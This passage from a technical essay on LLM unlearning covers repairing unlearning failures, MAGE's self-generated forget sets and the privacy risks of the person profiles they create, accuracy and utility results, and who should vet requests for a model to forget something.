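Repairing holes after finding them has worked badly. Ko and colleagues trained an LLMU model on the questions it had failed, after which no adjacent question received the lowest score. But harmful responses to the original prompts rose from zero to 10% with ordinary training and to 90% with a KL loss. They also put the failed questions into the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Harmful responses stayed at zero, but the share of adjacent questions that failed was 8.1% after one round, 65.2% after two and 27.6%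 after three. Each round replaced most of the earlier retain examples, which may have brought back earlier failures. These results favour choosing adjacent questions before training and holding some out for the final test.

### A file about a person

King's birthplace and pen names are public, but the same procedure works for a private person if the model has learned enough about them. Li and colleagues automate it in MAGE, which starts with a name or a short description. MAGE prompts the target model for facts about the person ten times, extracts the names and events from the replies, and keeps those that appear in at least two or three replies, depending on the dataset. It then queries the model about how each one relates to the person and repeats the process. For a celebrity in RWKU, this took an average of 88 rounds, or up to about 880 queries.

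Probing the model about a person produces a profile of them, ranked by how consistently the model repeats each item. Anyone with access to the model could compile this profile, but if an engineer's copy leaks, they no longer have to. The forbidden list is a shorter version of the profile. Filters that check answers as the model writes them need the list for as long as they run, while a method that changes the weights needs it only for training and testing.

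Some of the profile will be false. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors, MAGE recovered the correct birth year, 1956, but also recorded 1931. It found three of his books and added others he never wrote, such as *The Oasis of Paris*. A similar mistake about a real person could be an invented illness or conviction, and a reader might believe it because the file is supposed to record what the model knows.

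False statements do not necessarily harm the training. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements in MAGE's forget set from none to all, and the results of gradient ascent barely changed. This differs from the TOFU experiment in which training the model to forget facts it had never learned damaged other knowledge. The difference is probably because MAGE's false statements are ones the model already tends to make. The result also suggests that the training acts on the person's name more than on the facts. That suits a request to forget a whole person, but not a request to forget one address.

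The main advantage of self-generation is privacy, since it avoids the secondary leakage that a submitted forget set or an outside generator can cause. A name is also easier to audit than a set of documents.

Self-generated questions can also suppress a target well, but unlearning with them can damage other knowledge. With NPO on Llama 2 7B, MAGE lowered the average score on questions about eight celebrities from 0.678 to 0.330, slightly further than questions that GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia (0.369). MAGE also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.690 to 0.404, compared with 0.453 for the GPT-4o questions, and a general trivia score from 0.406 to 0.166.

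If an outside generator is necessary, it can write templates with a blank for the name, as GPT-5 did for BiForget. The provider then fills in the name and collects the answers on its own machines. Every record should carry a label saying it is unverified model output, and only the people doing the unlearning should have access to it. They should delete the file after the final test. The original model needs the same protection, because it can produce the file again, and methods such as NPO and DPO keep a copy of that model during training.

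None of these precautions establishes whether the request is legitimate. The requester may be a politician who wants a model to forget a conviction, or a company that wants it to forget a product recall. Kale and Harris acknowledge that the methods they test could suppress factual or beneficial information. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for freedom of expression and information, but an unlearning algorithm treats a home address and a fraud conviction alike. Someone other than the requester therefore has to check who is asking and read the forbidden list before training begins. The provider should also record what it agreed to suppress, in general terms that omit the private details.
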